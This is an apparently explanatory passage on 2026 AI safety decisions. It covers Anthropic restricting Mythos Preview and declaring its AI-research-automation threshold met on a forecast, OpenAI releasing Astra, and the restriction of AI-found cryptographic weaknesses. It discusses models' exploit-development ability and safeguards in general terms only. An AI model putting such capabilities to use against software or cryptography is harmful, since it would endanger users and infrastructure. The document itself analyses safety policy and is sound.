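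Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its scaling policy didn't require it to, while OpenAI broadly released Astra, a model with its highest danger rating. The difference makes some sense because, by September, defenders had had five months to repair flaws, similar skills were available elsewhere, and OpenAI had built stronger safeguards. OpenAI still relied heavily on those safeguards, because Astra was better at developing exploits than Mythos Preview had been. Its decision also shows that a high danger rating doesn't mean a company will keep a model private.

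### A threshold met by a forecast

In November, Anthropic made a safety decision that relied explicitly on a forecast. Its scaling policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Models would meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities will improve at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly a major reason.

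Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would normally make in two. If computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so Anthropic would have to reach 81 in one year. It also compares the pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so one impressive release isn't enough.

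In April, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas, and the company thought productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further to double overall progress. It also recognised a weakness in judging by past scores, because the rise up to Mythos Preview reflected earlier models' contributions to research and did not show how much Mythos Preview would contribute to the next models.

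On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before.

Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to improve security and monitoring before it needs them. Under the July version of the policy, if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer has to examine the report. A false alarm creates some unnecessary work, but that seems minor compared with noticing too late that a model has crossed the threshold.

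An expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result, though, especially when the company keeps most of the evidence secret. Anthropic could help by publishing the rate of progress it expects, with a range and a date. If progress then fell outside the range, readers could tell whether the company had been too worried or not worried enough.

Anthropic's main policy had no such threshold for exploit development. If the company had written one in 2025 that counted expected as well as observed ability, Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits might have led it to prepare for a stronger successor. It would still have had to guess how much stronger the successor would be, but it could have arranged a longer internal review and contacted software maintainers before that model was finished.

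### Restricting a discovery

By December, the debate had moved from restricting models to restricting discoveries made with them. The New York Times reported early that month that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data, and to leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, but believed these posed no immediate threat to the public.

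Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on December 5. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A company can block a model from attacking one cryptographic method and still leave it useful for almost everything else. An attack that the model has already found is harder to restrict, because a single mathematical idea can be enough to repeat it, and even a short leak could reveal that idea. Defenders may also need years of warning, because a weak method may be built into millions of devices that have to keep working with one another, and repairing it can take much longer than fixing an ordinary software flaw.

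That month, Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that discoveries should be disclosed carefully but the research should not be slowed. She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This is a strong argument against a long pause, because the people who need to design replacements would lose time while researchers elsewhere carried on. It is a weaker argument against temporarily keeping the details of an attack private, as long as the people responsible for the replacements know which methods to stop using.
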